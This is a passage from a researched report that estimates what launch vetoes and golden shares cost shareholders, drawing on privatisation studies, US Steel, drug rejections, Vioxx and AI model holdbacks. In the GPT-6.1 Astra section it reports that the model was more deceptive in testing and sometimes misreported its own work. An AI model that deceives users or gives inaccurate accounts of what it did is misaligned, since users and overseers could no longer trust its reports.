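A veto over product releases would be a largely new use of golden shares. It would involve the holder in the company's regular business, because an AI developer may release several models a year, whereas a company might sell a refinery once in decades. A few governments have had powers broad enough to stop a product. *Government Control of Privatized Firms* (Bortolotti and Faccio, 2008) reports that the French government's representative could veto any board resolution at the defence company Thomson-CSF, and that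 some Turkish golden shares extended to everyday management.

### Do golden shares lower valuations?

The largest estimate of the cost comes from a study by Boardman and Laurin, described by Oxera, of 99 companies that governments privatised between 1980 and 1995. Shareholders' returns over the first three years were 53 to 62 percentage points lower at companies with a golden share, after adjustment for industry, country and other differences. An investor who would otherwise have doubled his money would have gained 38 to 47 percent.

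The estimated shortfall in returns is probably far more than the vetoes themselves cost. Investors could read about the golden share in the prospectus, so the starting price should already have reflected its cost. Low returns over the next three years probably mean either that investors kept underestimating the cost or that the companies did badly for other reasons. British electricity companies returned 116 percent over their first three years and water companies returned 76 percent, even though the government held golden shares in both. The estimate must therefore depend heavily on how the study adjusted for industry and country.

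Bortolotti and Faccio (2006), in *Reluctant privatization*, found that special government powers had no significant negative effect on valuation. They matched 141 privatised companies in developed countries with private companies of similar size, mostly in the same country and industry, and compared their ratios of market value to book value. The privatised companies had lower ratios, but the average gap narrowed from 1.38 in 1997 to 0.61 in 2000. Larger government voting stakes were associated with higher valuations, which Bortolotti and Faccio attribute to bailouts. About 14 percent of the companies still under government control received a bailout during the period, compared with 6.5 percent of the others.

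Golden shares may still cost shareholders money despite this result. With only 141 pairs of companies and such large differences between them, a 5 percent discount would be hard to detect. The test also combined vetoes over takeovers with rights to appoint directors and approve business decisions, and these powers may have quite different costs. The later version of the paper, published in a finance journal, omits the valuation test.

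Oxera compared six European companies with similar companies abroad. Four did worse, mainly in operating measures such as output per employee, while BAA and the Portuguese cement maker Cimpor did better. Most of BAA's foreign counterparts still had large state shareholdings, so the comparison could not show how BAA would have performed without government influence.

### When Britain's golden shares expired

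Britain's regional electricity companies provide the clearest evidence on takeovers. The government sold all twelve in December 1990 but kept a golden share in each until March 31, 1995. These golden shares stopped any investor from holding 15 percent or more of a company's votes. Share prices did not react on the day the golden shares expired, because investors had known the date for more than four years.

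The reaction came earlier, on December 14, 1994, when the conglomerate Trafalgar House announced that it might bid for one of the companies, Northern Electric. Northern's shares rose 10 percent beyond the market's movement, and those of the other eleven companies rose 6.6 percent on average. In February the competition authorities allowed the bid, and the abnormal returns were 11.6 percent for Northern and about 4 percent for the others. Trafalgar's bid lapsed in March, but within two years of the golden shares' expiry, eleven of the twelve companies had merged or found a buyer.

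The 6.6 percent rise shows that investors had underestimated how much buyers would want these companies. It does not measure the cost of the golden shares, since investors already knew the golden shares would expire, but it does suggest that a permanent one would have cost shareholders a lot. Suppose a company is worth £100 a share on its own and a buyer would pay £120. A permanent ban on takeovers costs shareholders £20 a share. If the ban lasts five years and investors require a return of 10 percent a year, the £20 premium is worth about £12.40 today, so the ban costs only about £7.60.

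The electricity regulator was a bigger threat to shareholders than the golden shares were. On March 7, 1995, he announced that he was considering tighter price controls, and the companies' shares fell by an average of 16 percent in one day. The Times argued that Trafalgar's bid had exposed how profitable the companies were. If so, the prospect of takeovers brought shareholders a premium but also cost them some future profits.

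### Why court rulings barely moved prices

The European Court of Justice struck down most of the golden shares it reviewed because they discouraged investment from other countries. Of its 18 rulings between 2000 and 2013, only two upheld the government's arrangement, according to *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a briefing by the European Corporate Governance Institute. The court allowed a golden share only if it served an important public interest, did not discriminate against foreigners, and went no further than necessary.

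On June 4, 2002, the court ruled against France's powers over the oil company Elf Aquitaine but upheld Belgium's powers over two gas companies. France could block sales of certain Elf assets, and investors needed its approval to hold large stakes. The court accepted that protecting energy supplies might justify such powers, but rejected them because nothing limited the minister's discretion. Belgium could oppose sales of strategic assets only to protect minimum gas supplies, and had to act within strict time limits.

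If investors thought golden shares were costly, share prices should have risen when the court struck them down. Oxera examined official announcements, rulings and abolitions at its six companies and found no convincing rise. BAA's shares gained around the ruling against its golden share in May 2003, but the gain had disappeared 20 trading days later.

The lack of a reaction is weak evidence that golden shares cost nothing, because the cases took years and investors could often predict the result. Losing a golden share also did not always reduce a government's influence. ECGI cites Benjamin Werner's finding that governments gave up golden shares more readily when they had other ways to protect the same interests. France, for example, could still screen foreign investments in energy.

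Cimpor's shares rose in June 2000 when a buyer made an offer that depended on the Portuguese government giving up its special rights. This is further evidence that shareholders lose when a government can prevent a sale.

### The US government's veto at US Steel

The golden share in US Steel covers business decisions as well as ownership. The US government obtained it in June 2025 in return for letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025) reports that the company needs President Donald Trump's consent for decisions such as closing or idling plants, moving production or jobs abroad, cutting promised investment, buying American competitors and changing its name or headquarters. Trump can also appoint a director. When he leaves office, the veto passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments,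 with no expiry date. A lawyer told S&P Global that he understood the share to carry no equity.

Nippon Steel paid $55 a share in cash for US Steel, or $14.9 billion in total. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the same price Nippon had originally offered in late 2023. US Steel's shareholders therefore received the full price and bore none of the golden share's cost. Nippon accepted that cost and committed to invest $11 billion in US Steel's facilities, presumably because it still expected the purchase to be worthwhile.

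No share price measures the size of the cost to US Steel's shareholders. Before the sale, US Steel's share price depended on how likely shareholders were to receive the $55 per share that Nippon had offered. Even if the golden share was going to lower the company's value by 10 percent, a shareholder who was certain to be paid would still have valued each share at $55. Since the sale, US Steel has been a wholly owned subsidiary, and its shares no longer trade. Nippon's shares trade in Tokyo, but approval of the deal brought it a steel company, expensive commitments and a government veto all at once, so its share price doesn't show the effect of the veto separately.

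In September 2025, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company reversed the plan after Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, warned that Trump would use his veto. In November, Trump appointed a Commerce Department lawyer to the board and authorized another department official to exercise the president's consent rights (Trump (2025), in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*).

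The golden share may also have helped US Steel's workers. *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a Bloomberg Law article republished by Portside, quotes labour experts who thought it would strengthen the United Steelworkers union in its negotiations with the company. The veto already protected jobs from moving overseas, so the union did not have to make concessions for that protection. But the experts expected US Steel to be more reluctant to raise wages, because it could no longer freely change its investment plans if the economy weakened.

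In November 2026, the United Steelworkers and US Steel reached a tentative agreement covering more than 10,000 workers, with $4.5 billion of investment at unionised sites, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026). It is unclear how much of this was due to the golden share. But a veto can impose costs even if its holder never formally uses it, so counting blocked decisions would understate its effect.

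A comparison with a rival could understate the effect too. The same union negotiates with Cleveland-Cliffs, a listed steelmaker without a golden share, and usually seeks similar terms from both companies. If the veto over US Steel led to a more expensive contract at Cleveland-Cliffs, both companies would lose value, and the difference between them would be smaller than the veto's effect on US Steel.

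### Can a government stake make a company safer to own?

Chinese state funds have bought small stakes with special rights, known as golden shares, in several internet companies. ECGI reports that the government acquired golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent in 2023. These stakes are typically about 1 percent of a subsidiary, not of the listed parent company. In 2020, a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of the main Chinese operating company of Weibo, a social network. According to Weibo's annual report, the investor could appoint one of the operating company's three directors and veto some decisions about content and financing.

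A veto over a social network's content is closer to a launch veto than most European golden shares are, because content is a large part of the product. Alibaba and Tencent also develop AI models, so the Chinese state already has stakes of this kind in AI developers. However, the terms at Weibo cover content and financing, not the release of AI models.

Some observers think such a stake can benefit shareholders by reducing political risk. Suppose investors see a 10 percent chance that the government will suddenly ban a service that accounts for 30 percent of a company's value. The expected loss is 3 percent. If a government director can warn the company about problems early, the chance of a ban might fall to 4 percent and the expected loss to 1.2 percent. Even if the director's demands cost the company 1 percent of its value, the shares would be worth 0.8 percent more with the stake.

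Share prices are a poor test of this argument. Many foreign investors first heard about Weibo's arrangement in 2021, during a government crackdown that was lowering share prices across the industry. News of the Alibaba stake came in January 2023, when prices were recovering as the crackdown eased. The government also created the risk that its stakes were supposed to reduce, so investors may have welcomed a stake only because they feared something worse.

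Companies sometimes invite government control. In 2025 the Australian shipbuilder Austal gave the Australian government a veto and information rights over its defence shipbuilding subsidiary, and an option to buy the subsidiary if Austal changed hands. ECGI describes this as a defensive shield. The arrangement could help Austal keep the government's trust, but it could also protect Austal's managers from a takeover that shareholders would like. An AI developer that offered a government a veto over dangerous models might have similarly mixed motives.

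### Narrow and open-ended vetoes

Investors can estimate the cost of a narrow veto from the decisions it covers. Suppose a government can block only the sale of a company's gas pipelines. If investors see a 10 percent chance of an offer for the pipelines that would raise the company's value by 20 percent, and expect the government to refuse it, the veto costs them an expected 2 percent of the company's value. If the government can block any decision for any reason, investors would have to repeat this calculation for decisions they can't yet foresee.

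An open-ended veto also lets its holder demand unrelated favours in return for consent. If closing a plant would save a company $500 million, a government that can refuse for any reason could ask for almost that much in new investment elsewhere. The government would have much less bargaining power if it had to convince a court that the closure threatened the country's gas supplies.

A time limit on a veto makes its cost easier to estimate. Suppose an AI company worth $100 billion has a new model that would earn $4 billion a year. If a safety body can delay the release for at most three months, the company loses at most about $1 billion, or 1 percent of its value, unless a rival takes its customers during the delay. Without a limit, it could lose everything the model would have earned.

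The veto held by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee covers safety decisions such as model releases, but not the sale of the company. The committee can halt a model even if it has passed the company's own risk thresholds, so investors cannot use those thresholds to predict which models it will stop. They can estimate what a blocked model would have earned, but have little basis for predicting how often the committee will block one.

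## How do share prices react when a launch is delayed or stopped?

A company's shares typically fall by 4 or 5 percent when it announces that a new product will be late. That is at least twice the 2 percent cost of each stop in the first example of the valuation formula. But part of the fall reflects whatever went wrong with the product, which would have hurt the company with or without a veto. Anthropic and OpenAI have both held back models, but they presented the decisions as their own, and neither had a public share price at the time.

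### What an ordinary delay costs

*Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* (Hendricks and Singhal, 1997) studied 101 companies that announced they would miss a promised launch date. After adjusting for market movements, the companies lost an average of 5.25 percent of their market value, or $119 million in 1991 dollars. Companies in highly competitive industries lost more, while large and diversified companies lost less because a single late product mattered less to their profits.

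Later studies found larger average losses. Chen, Chung and colleagues (2007), in *Intra-Industry Effects of Delayed New Product Introductions*, collected 324 delay announcements from 1989 to 1997 and found an average fall of 11.4 percent over two days. The median was only 4.06 percent, so a minority of very large losses pulled up the average. Losses could be especially large at a company that depended on one product. In 1992 the biotechnology company Centocor lost 41 percent of its value in a day, after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found too little data to approve its main drug. A large AI developer already has several models on sale, so the median is probably a better guide to its losses than the average.

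Hendricks and Singhal later examined about 450 companies that delayed products between 1987 and 2003. These companies lost about 12 percent of their value on average, according to Georgia Tech's *Profits Crash When Firms Delay Product Launches*. Singhal says software and hardware makers are particularly vulnerable because their products soon become obsolete and customers can buy from a rival. AI developers' products also become obsolete quickly, and their customers can also buy from rivals.

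Hendricks and Singhal consider the market's reaction rational because profits fell too. In *The Effect of Product Introduction Delays on Operating Performance*, they report a median abnormal fall in return on assets of 2.7 to 3.4 percent over the three years around the announcement. This reasonably supports their view, although bad management might cause both the delays and the lower profits.

*Event studies on the market value effects of new product introduction delays* (Mitchell, 2023) found that delays between 1999 and 2018 lowered the value of even large companies, those in the S&P 500. More profitable companies and those that advertised heavily lost more.

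If each stop cost 5.25 percent, the governance discount in the first example of the valuation formula would rise from 1 percent to 7.5 percent. With the median from Chen and colleagues' sample, it would rise to 5.1 percent.

### Why shares fall by more than the lost sales

These figures probably overstate what a veto would cost. The $100 billion company in the example earns $10 billion a year for its shareholders. If it earned nothing for three months, it would lose $2.5 billion, or 2.5 percent of its value. The median estimated delay was three months among the 73 announcements in Chen and colleagues' sample that included an estimate, and most companies presumably had other products to sell in the meantime. A fall of 4 or 5 percent must therefore include something else, such as customers lost for good, extra development costs or bad news about the product.

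When a committee vetoes a launch because of a flaw in the product, the fall in the share price reflects the bad news about the flaw as well as the effect of the veto. Suppose investors expect a new AI model to add $30 billion to its developer's value, but tests then reveal a serious flaw. Releasing the model anyway would add only $10 billion, because many customers would stop trusting it. If a committee makes the company repair the model first, it will add $8 billion. The company's value falls by $22 billion when investors learn about the flaw and the committee's decision, but the veto accounts for only $2 billion of that. If releasing the flawed model would have added just $5 billion, the veto would have saved shareholders $3 billion, and the company's value would still have fallen by $22 billion.

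A veto could also make the shares fall by more than the cost of one blocked launch, if it leads investors to expect more vetoes. Suppose they thought the committee would block a launch once every 20 years, at a cost of 2 percent of the company's value each time, and the first veto convinces them that it will block one every five years. The expected cost rises by 0.3 percent a year, which lowers the company's value by 3 percent when r is 10 percent. Adding the 2 percent cost of the first veto, the shares fall by 5 percent, unless investors also expect a stricter committee to prevent more accidents.

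Later stops should then cause smaller falls, because investors would already know that the committee was strict. Mitchell's study of Boeing's 787 Dreamliner offers a possible parallel, since the first delay, in 2007, hurt share prices more than a further delay in 2009. But the financial crisis came between the two, and two delays to one aircraft cannot establish a general pattern.

A company may limit the fall in its share price by saying how long a delay will last. Chen and colleagues report that Hendricks and Singhal found some evidence of smaller losses at companies that gave an estimate. Customers are more willing to wait for a product if they know when it will arrive. A safety committee could help limit losses in the same way by setting a date for its next decision.

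A delay can raise or lower rivals' share prices. When the chipmaker AMD postponed its K5 processor in 1995, shares in its competitor Intel rose about 3 percent. But shares in Centocor's rivals fell along with its own, presumably because investors thought the rivals might have trouble with the FDA too. Across the whole sample, Chen and colleagues found that rivals' shares fell an average of 0.28 percent. Because each company had many rivals, their combined loss of $179 million was larger than the $122 million lost by the company with the late product (both in 1989 prices).

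Stopping the launch of an AI model could lower or raise rivals' share prices. If a company holds back a model because it deceives users, investors may suspect that other developers' models do the same. But Chen and colleagues found that rivals did better in competitive and fast-growing industries, where customers have alternatives and new customers are less willing to wait. The AI industry is both competitive and fast-growing, so a developer whose committee stops a launch would probably lose some business to rivals.

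### When a regulator blocks a medicine

Medicine is the best-documented industry in which an outside body routinely blocks products that companies want to sell. An FDA rejection reveals problems with the drug rather than a new power or an unexpectedly strict regulator, because investors have always known that the FDA can reject drugs.

*How does news affect biopharma stock prices?* (Cho, Singh and Lo, 2024) examined about 500,000 news releases on 1,012 companies between 2000 and 2022. It separated biotechnology companies, which are usually smaller and depend on fewer products, from pharmaceutical companies. The table shows average abnormal returns on the day of the news. A dash means the category was not among the ten with the largest falls for pharmaceutical companies.

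| News | Number of cases | All companies | Biotechnology | Pharmaceutical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad trial results | 49 | −13.6% | −26.0% | −4.3% |
| Trial suspended | 154 | −9.3% | −14.0% | – |
| Approval denied | 99 | −9.2% | −16.3% | −5.8% |
| Company withdraws its application | 71 | −4.7% | −10.4% | – |
| Product discontinued | 297 | −4.4% | −9.0% | – |

The suspended trials are the category closest to clinical holds, which are FDA orders to stop testing a drug on people. But the category does not show whether the regulator or the company suspended a trial.

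Shares fell about twice as far when a regulator denied approval as when a company withdrew its own application. Companies may withdraw applications after other bad news has already lowered their share price, and the drugs in the two groups probably differ in value, so this gap doesn't show that investors dislike outside vetoes twice as much as managers' decisions.

Large companies lose a much smaller share of their market value than small ones when a drug is rejected. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal's *CRLs Unveiled* (2025) covers 70 listed companies that received complete response letters, which the FDA sends when it declines to approve a drug in its current form. Companies worth less than $10 billion lost an average of 25 percent, while larger ones lost 3 percent. Even bad trial results may do little harm to a large company. Hwang (2013), in *Stock Market Returns and Clinical Trial Results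 of Investigational Compounds*, found a median loss of 1.7 percent among large drug companies.

A 3 percent loss is surprisingly small given how long these delays last. According to Alvarez & Marsal, drugs that received such a letter took an average of 631 days from submission to approval, about nine months longer than the standard one-year review. The largest AI developers are worth far more than $10 billion, but they may depend more on their newest model than a drug company with dozens of medicines depends on any one of them. Their losses could therefore be larger than 3 percent.

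The size of a fall also depends on what investors expected. Suppose investors see an 80 percent chance that the FDA will approve a company's drug, and the company would be worth $105 million after approval or $80 million after rejection. It is then worth $100 million before the decision, so rejection lowers its value by 20 percent, while approval raises it by only 5 percent. *Abnormal returns around the announcement of clinical trial study results*, a master's thesis from Aalto University, found that the odds of success help explain why good and bad news have unequal effects, at least for larger companies.

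A rejection can raise the share price if investors expected something worse. BioWorld (2026) reported that Aquestive Therapeutics' shares rose 39 percent in February 2026, after the FDA declined for the time being to approve one of its products, because the decision clarified what the regulator required.

Much of the fall in a share price may also come before the regulator acts. Shares in Halozyme Therapeutics plunged after the company stopped a cancer trial because an independent monitoring committee had warned of possible blood clots. When the FDA imposed a clinical hold days later, the shares fell only 3 percent more, according to Fierce Biotech. A study that measured only the price change on the day of the hold would greatly understate what investors lost when the trial stopped.

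*How the FDA Moves Markets* (Schuster, 2026), an undergraduate thesis using minute-by-minute prices from 2010 to 2024, found limited evidence of abnormal returns immediately after FDA decisions, although prices became more volatile, especially after rejections. This may be because companies often announce decisions when the market is closed, so much of the price change happens before trading begins. The daily studies include that overnight change and are probably the better guide to the total loss.

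An FDA rejection also affects competition differently from a veto by a company's own committee. Every drug company needs the FDA's approval, so a rival cannot sell an equally dangerous medicine, whereas a committee at one AI developer has no power over the others. For a large company, the loss from an FDA rejection may therefore understate the loss from a committee's veto.

### Vioxx and the cost of a harmful product

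A veto can also save investors the cost of releasing a harmful product. On September 30, 2004, Merck withdrew its arthritis drug Vioxx after a trial confirmed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck's shares fell nearly 27 percent in a day, cutting its market value by $25 billion, according to CNN/Money's *Merck yanks arthritis drug Vioxx* (2004).

Merck lost $25 billion in market value when it withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, far more than the direct cost of the withdrawal. The company expected a charge of $700 million to $750 million for returned pills, unsold stock and sales lost in the rest of the year, according to the Taipei Times (2004). The loss of Vioxx's long-term sales does not easily explain the rest, because $25 billion was ten times the drug's worldwide sales in 2003. Investors were probably also worried about lawsuits and about Merck's shortage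 of new drugs to replace Vioxx.

Merck withdrew Vioxx voluntarily. Its chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, said the company could probably have kept selling the drug with new warnings on the label, but called withdrawal "the responsible course to take", as KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns* reports. The 27 percent fall in Merck's share price does not mean the withdrawal was bad for shareholders. Most of the loss might have followed from the trial results anyway, and more patients would have had grounds to sue if Merck had kept selling the drug.

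The case suggests roughly how often a veto must prevent a disaster to be worthwhile for shareholders. If each stop costs 5.25 percent of a company's value and each disaster costs 27 percent, about one stop in five must prevent a disaster. If each stop costs 3 percent, as a rejection does for large drug companies, one in nine is enough. Both rates are much higher than the one in 30 in the earlier example, which assumed cheaper stops and a worse disaster.

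These ratios are very uncertain. Blocking Vioxx from the start would have cost Merck several years of sales, so a veto would have saved it less than $25 billion. But an accident with an advanced AI model could cost its developer far more than 27 percent of its value, which would justify a stricter committee.

### Claude in 2022

Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 was the most expensive of this kind, if it meant giving up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot. The company trained the first version of Claude that spring but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and quickly attracted tens of millions of users. Anthropic released Claude publicly in March 2023, explaining that it had begun to deploy the model once the gap between Claude and other public systems was smaller.

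The decision belonged to Anthropic's leaders and no veto body was involved, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust did not receive its power over the company's board until 2023.

Nobody can say how much Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude cost the company. Claude might have become as popular as ChatGPT, or it might have attracted little attention because few people had heard of Anthropic. The cost of a delay depends heavily on what rivals do. Anthropic could not stop OpenAI from launching, and many people who tried ChatGPT in the winter it launched kept using it.

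Investors still funded Anthropic, which raised $450 million in May 2023, but ChatGPT's success had made them eager to back almost any serious competitor. Anthropic may therefore have lost customers by waiting but gained investors because OpenAI launched first. The funding round reflects both effects, so it can't be used to estimate what the delay cost.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its skill at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. Anthropic presented the restriction as its own policy, not as an order from its trustees.

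The restriction was partial and fairly short. Some organisations had access from the start, and in June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with extra safeguards. Suppose a company worth $500 billion could have earned an extra $1 billion a month from an unrestricted release. A two-month delay would cost it $2 billion, or 0.4 percent of its value, provided its customers waited.

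Investors also learned from the announcement that Anthropic had built an unusually powerful model. If this news raised their estimate of the company's value by $50 billion and the restriction lowered it by $2 billion, its valuation would rise from $500 billion to $548 billion in the next funding round. Somebody who compared the two valuations might conclude that investors had rewarded Anthropic for its caution, even though the increase came from its technology.

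A company could exaggerate a danger to attract investors. In this case, outside evidence suggests the danger was at least partly real. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and found a genuine jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. A better model makes its developer look more valuable, but restricting it also gives up more sales, so a high valuation afterwards is consistent with the restriction costing the developer either a little or a lot.

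### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed to meet the company's safety and alignment standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). In testing, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and for reporting its work to users.

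Jain is an OpenAI employee. Stanciuc's article mentions no decision by the Safety and Security Committee, but the committee's proceedings are confidential, so it may have been involved without the public knowing. Managers may also have cancelled the launch because they expected the committee to block it. If they would have cancelled it even without a committee, the veto power cost investors nothing in this case.

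The lost sales were probably modest. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A model that misreports its own work is also less useful to customers, especially if it was designed to handle demanding tasks with less human help. Some customers might have stopped using OpenAI's products if the company had released the model.

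The test results may have been worse news for investors than the missed launch date. They showed that OpenAI's latest round of training had made its model less honest, which could make later models slower and more expensive to develop. Any fall in OpenAI's value would have reflected both this technical setback and the cost of the company's caution.

### Can backers' shares reveal the cost?

OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly, so the next best evidence would be the share prices of its listed investors. Microsoft received about 27 percent of OpenAI in the company's 2025 reorganisation, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank owns about 13 percent, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble as AI Sell-Off* (2026).

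Microsoft is too large for this method to work. Suppose OpenAI is worth $1 trillion and loses 5.25 percent of that, or $52.5 billion, when it cancels a model. Microsoft's share of the loss would be about $14 billion. If Microsoft is worth $3 trillion, its shares should fall by less than 0.5 percent, which is well within their ordinary daily movements.

SoftBank is smaller and more dependent on OpenAI. If SoftBank is worth $200 billion, its part of the same loss is about $6.8 billion, or 3.4 percent of its value. A fall of that size would be detectable at a company with a steady share price, but SoftBank's shares moved much more than that several times in 2026. On November 20, for example, they fell by as much as 16.58 percent during a general sell-off of technology shares.

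The Tokyo market could first react to the cancellation on September 29, when the Nikkei fell 396 points, or 0.6 percent. News On Japan's *Nikkei Falls 396 Points as Ex-Dividend Drop and Rate Fears Weigh* attributes the fall to dividend adjustments, high bond yields and other general causes. Such a small movement in a broad index provides no useful evidence about OpenAI.

SoftBank's shares had fallen much further two weeks earlier, dropping 11.2 percent on September 14 after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for the industry to slow down (Chan, 2026, *Asian shares are mixed and OpenAI investor SoftBank shares plunge*). The Nikkei lost only 0.8 percent that day, so the general market does not explain the fall.

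An event study cannot show how much of SoftBank's fall was due to the prospect of slower AI development, because investors learned the same day that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. The analysts cited in Xinhua's *Tokyo stocks end mixed as AI slowdown calls weigh* (2026) blamed the fall on the OpenAI news. Their explanation is plausible, because SoftBank had also led a sharp fall in the Tokyo market in June after reports that OpenAI might delay its listing, according to News On Japan's *Nikkei Tumbles As AI Rally Reverses*.

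Even if calls for a slowdown caused the whole fall in share prices, the fall would be a poor measure of a launch veto's effect. An industry-wide slowdown could reduce sales for years, while a veto stops one product at one company. But a company that stops alone may also lose customers to its rivals.

SoftBank was still able to borrow large amounts to invest in OpenAI. It sought a loan of $10 billion and obtained $11.87 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*). On September 24 it announced a bond issue of about 1.76 trillion yen to finance a further $10 billion investment (News On Japan, *SoftBank Expands AI Investments With 1.76 Trillion Yen Bond Issue*).

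Both announcements came before the cancellation, so they do not show how lenders reacted to it. Lenders also have less reason than shareholders to care about a delayed model. If OpenAI lost 5 percent of its value, SoftBank's shareholders would be poorer, but its lenders would still expect to be repaid.

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 makes a more direct test possible, because its own share price will react if it holds back another model. The fall would have to be large to stand out from ordinary daily movements, and researchers would need to know whether the trustees had forced the decision or managers had made it.

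## What did OpenAI's investors demand, and what did they accept?

OpenAI's shares have never traded on a stock exchange, so the best evidence of how its investors regard the launch veto is the terms of their funding. They pressed hard to end the limits on their profits, and by 2025 they had made $26.6 billion conditional on a restructuring. No published term required OpenAI to weaken its safety committee. SoftBank promised another $30 billion four months after two state attorneys general had secured the committee's power to halt releases. Investors evidently accepted the veto, but they may have expected the committee to use it rarely and briefly.

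### A limit on profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power. OpenAI (2019) called the new arm a "capped-profit" company. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and any returns above that would belong to the non-profit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

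OpenAI's non-profit board controlled the company. Investors agreed in writing that the company's duty to its charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Directors with a stake could not vote on questions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The for-profit arm's later operating agreement warned investors that they could lose all their money, and said it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

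These terms gave the board far more than a launch veto. It could have cancelled every product, or merged OpenAI with a more careful rival and paid investors nothing. Microsoft still invested $1 billion that July. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could refuse to license a technology if licensing it was contrary to the mission. By 2024 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and had no seat on the non-profit's board, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*.

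Besides investing in OpenAI, Microsoft became its preferred partner for selling the technology, and nobody knows how much more Microsoft would have paid if the board had lacked its power. The investment therefore doesn't show that Microsoft thought the board's power had no effect on OpenAI's value.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker recounts that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, so the dismissal was not a launch veto. It still tested whether a board with full legal control could defy investors and staff.

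Public Citizen, a consumer group, described the pressure on OpenAI's board in a letter to California's attorney general. Investors pushed for Altman's return, Microsoft offered to hire him and everyone else at the company, and employees threatened to resign en masse. Many employees valued Altman's leadership, but they also stood to profit from a planned sale of their shares, which his departure had put at risk. After he returned, Microsoft received an observer's seat on the board.

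The employees' threat to leave worked because an AI developer is worth little without its researchers. A committee that delays one model is less likely to face such a threat, because a late launch gives employees much less reason to leave than the loss of their chief executive. But a long halt that lowered the value of employees' shares could provoke a similar threat.

In February 2024, investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital bought existing OpenAI shares at a valuation of $80 billion. A sale in April 2023 had valued the company at just under $30 billion, according to Wood's (2024) *OpenAI asks for money and demands fealty*.

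ChatGPT's success probably explains most of that increase. The crisis may have added something by persuading investors that the board would back down. Suppose investors lowered their estimate of the chance that the board would one day destroy half the company's value from 10 percent to 2 percent. Their expected loss would fall from 5 percent of the company's value to 1 percent. Investors could also have drawn the opposite lesson, since the board had just removed a popular chief executive without warning. Neither effect could be detected in a price that had nearly tripled.

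### The 2024 round

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Thrive led the round, and Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank took part. Investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not finish converting to a for-profit structure within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024).

Accounts of this right differ slightly. Hu and Cai, in *OpenAI's stunning $150 billion valuation hinges on upending corporate structure, sources say*, reported before the round closed that investors would receive convertible notes, loans that turn into shares. If OpenAI failed to restructure and remove the profit cap, the two sides would have to renegotiate the valuation used for the conversion, probably downward. The Fletcher School says the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI restructured. According to ITPro's *OpenAI just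 raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain*, only some of the investors had the right to renegotiate or withdraw.

A renegotiation would have come close to measuring the governance discount. Suppose an investor had lent $100 million. The loan would convert into 0.064 percent of the company at a valuation of $157 billion, or 0.1 percent if the parties had settled on $100 billion. At the lower valuation, the old structure would have cost OpenAI 36 percent of its value. But OpenAI restructured in time, so the parties never had to agree on a new valuation.

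Investors had good reason to care about the cap. OpenAI expected revenue of $3.7 billion and a loss of about $5 billion in 2024, according to CSET's *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion but departures point to difficult transition* (2024). A valuation of $157 billion made sense only if the company had some chance of enormous profits later, which a cap limits. Suppose an investor puts in $1 billion with a cap of ten times, and there is a 5 percent chance that the stake would otherwise be worth $30 billion. The cap would take $20 billion in that case, so the expected loss is $1 billion, as much as the original investment, before allowing for the years of waiting.

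OpenAI also had bargaining power. Hu and Cai reported strong demand for the round, and ITPro reported that OpenAI got investors to agree not to fund its rivals. Investors who accepted that restriction probably saved their bargaining power for the terms they cared about most.

### SoftBank's condition

SoftBank's commitment in March 2025 gives the clearest picture, because the company published its main terms. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) sets out two payments, and the size of the later one depended on the restructuring:

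| Payment | If OpenAI restructured in time | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| December 2025 | $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Total | $40 billion | $20 billion |

OpenAI therefore stood to lose $20 billion. Investors might also have reclaimed $6.6 billion from the 2024 round, so a total of $26.6 billion depended on the restructuring.

SoftBank's condition was that OpenAI complete "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025, or in some circumstances by early 2026. A waterfall sets the order in which a company's owners get paid and how much each receives. The published condition did not mention who appointed the directors or who could stop a release.

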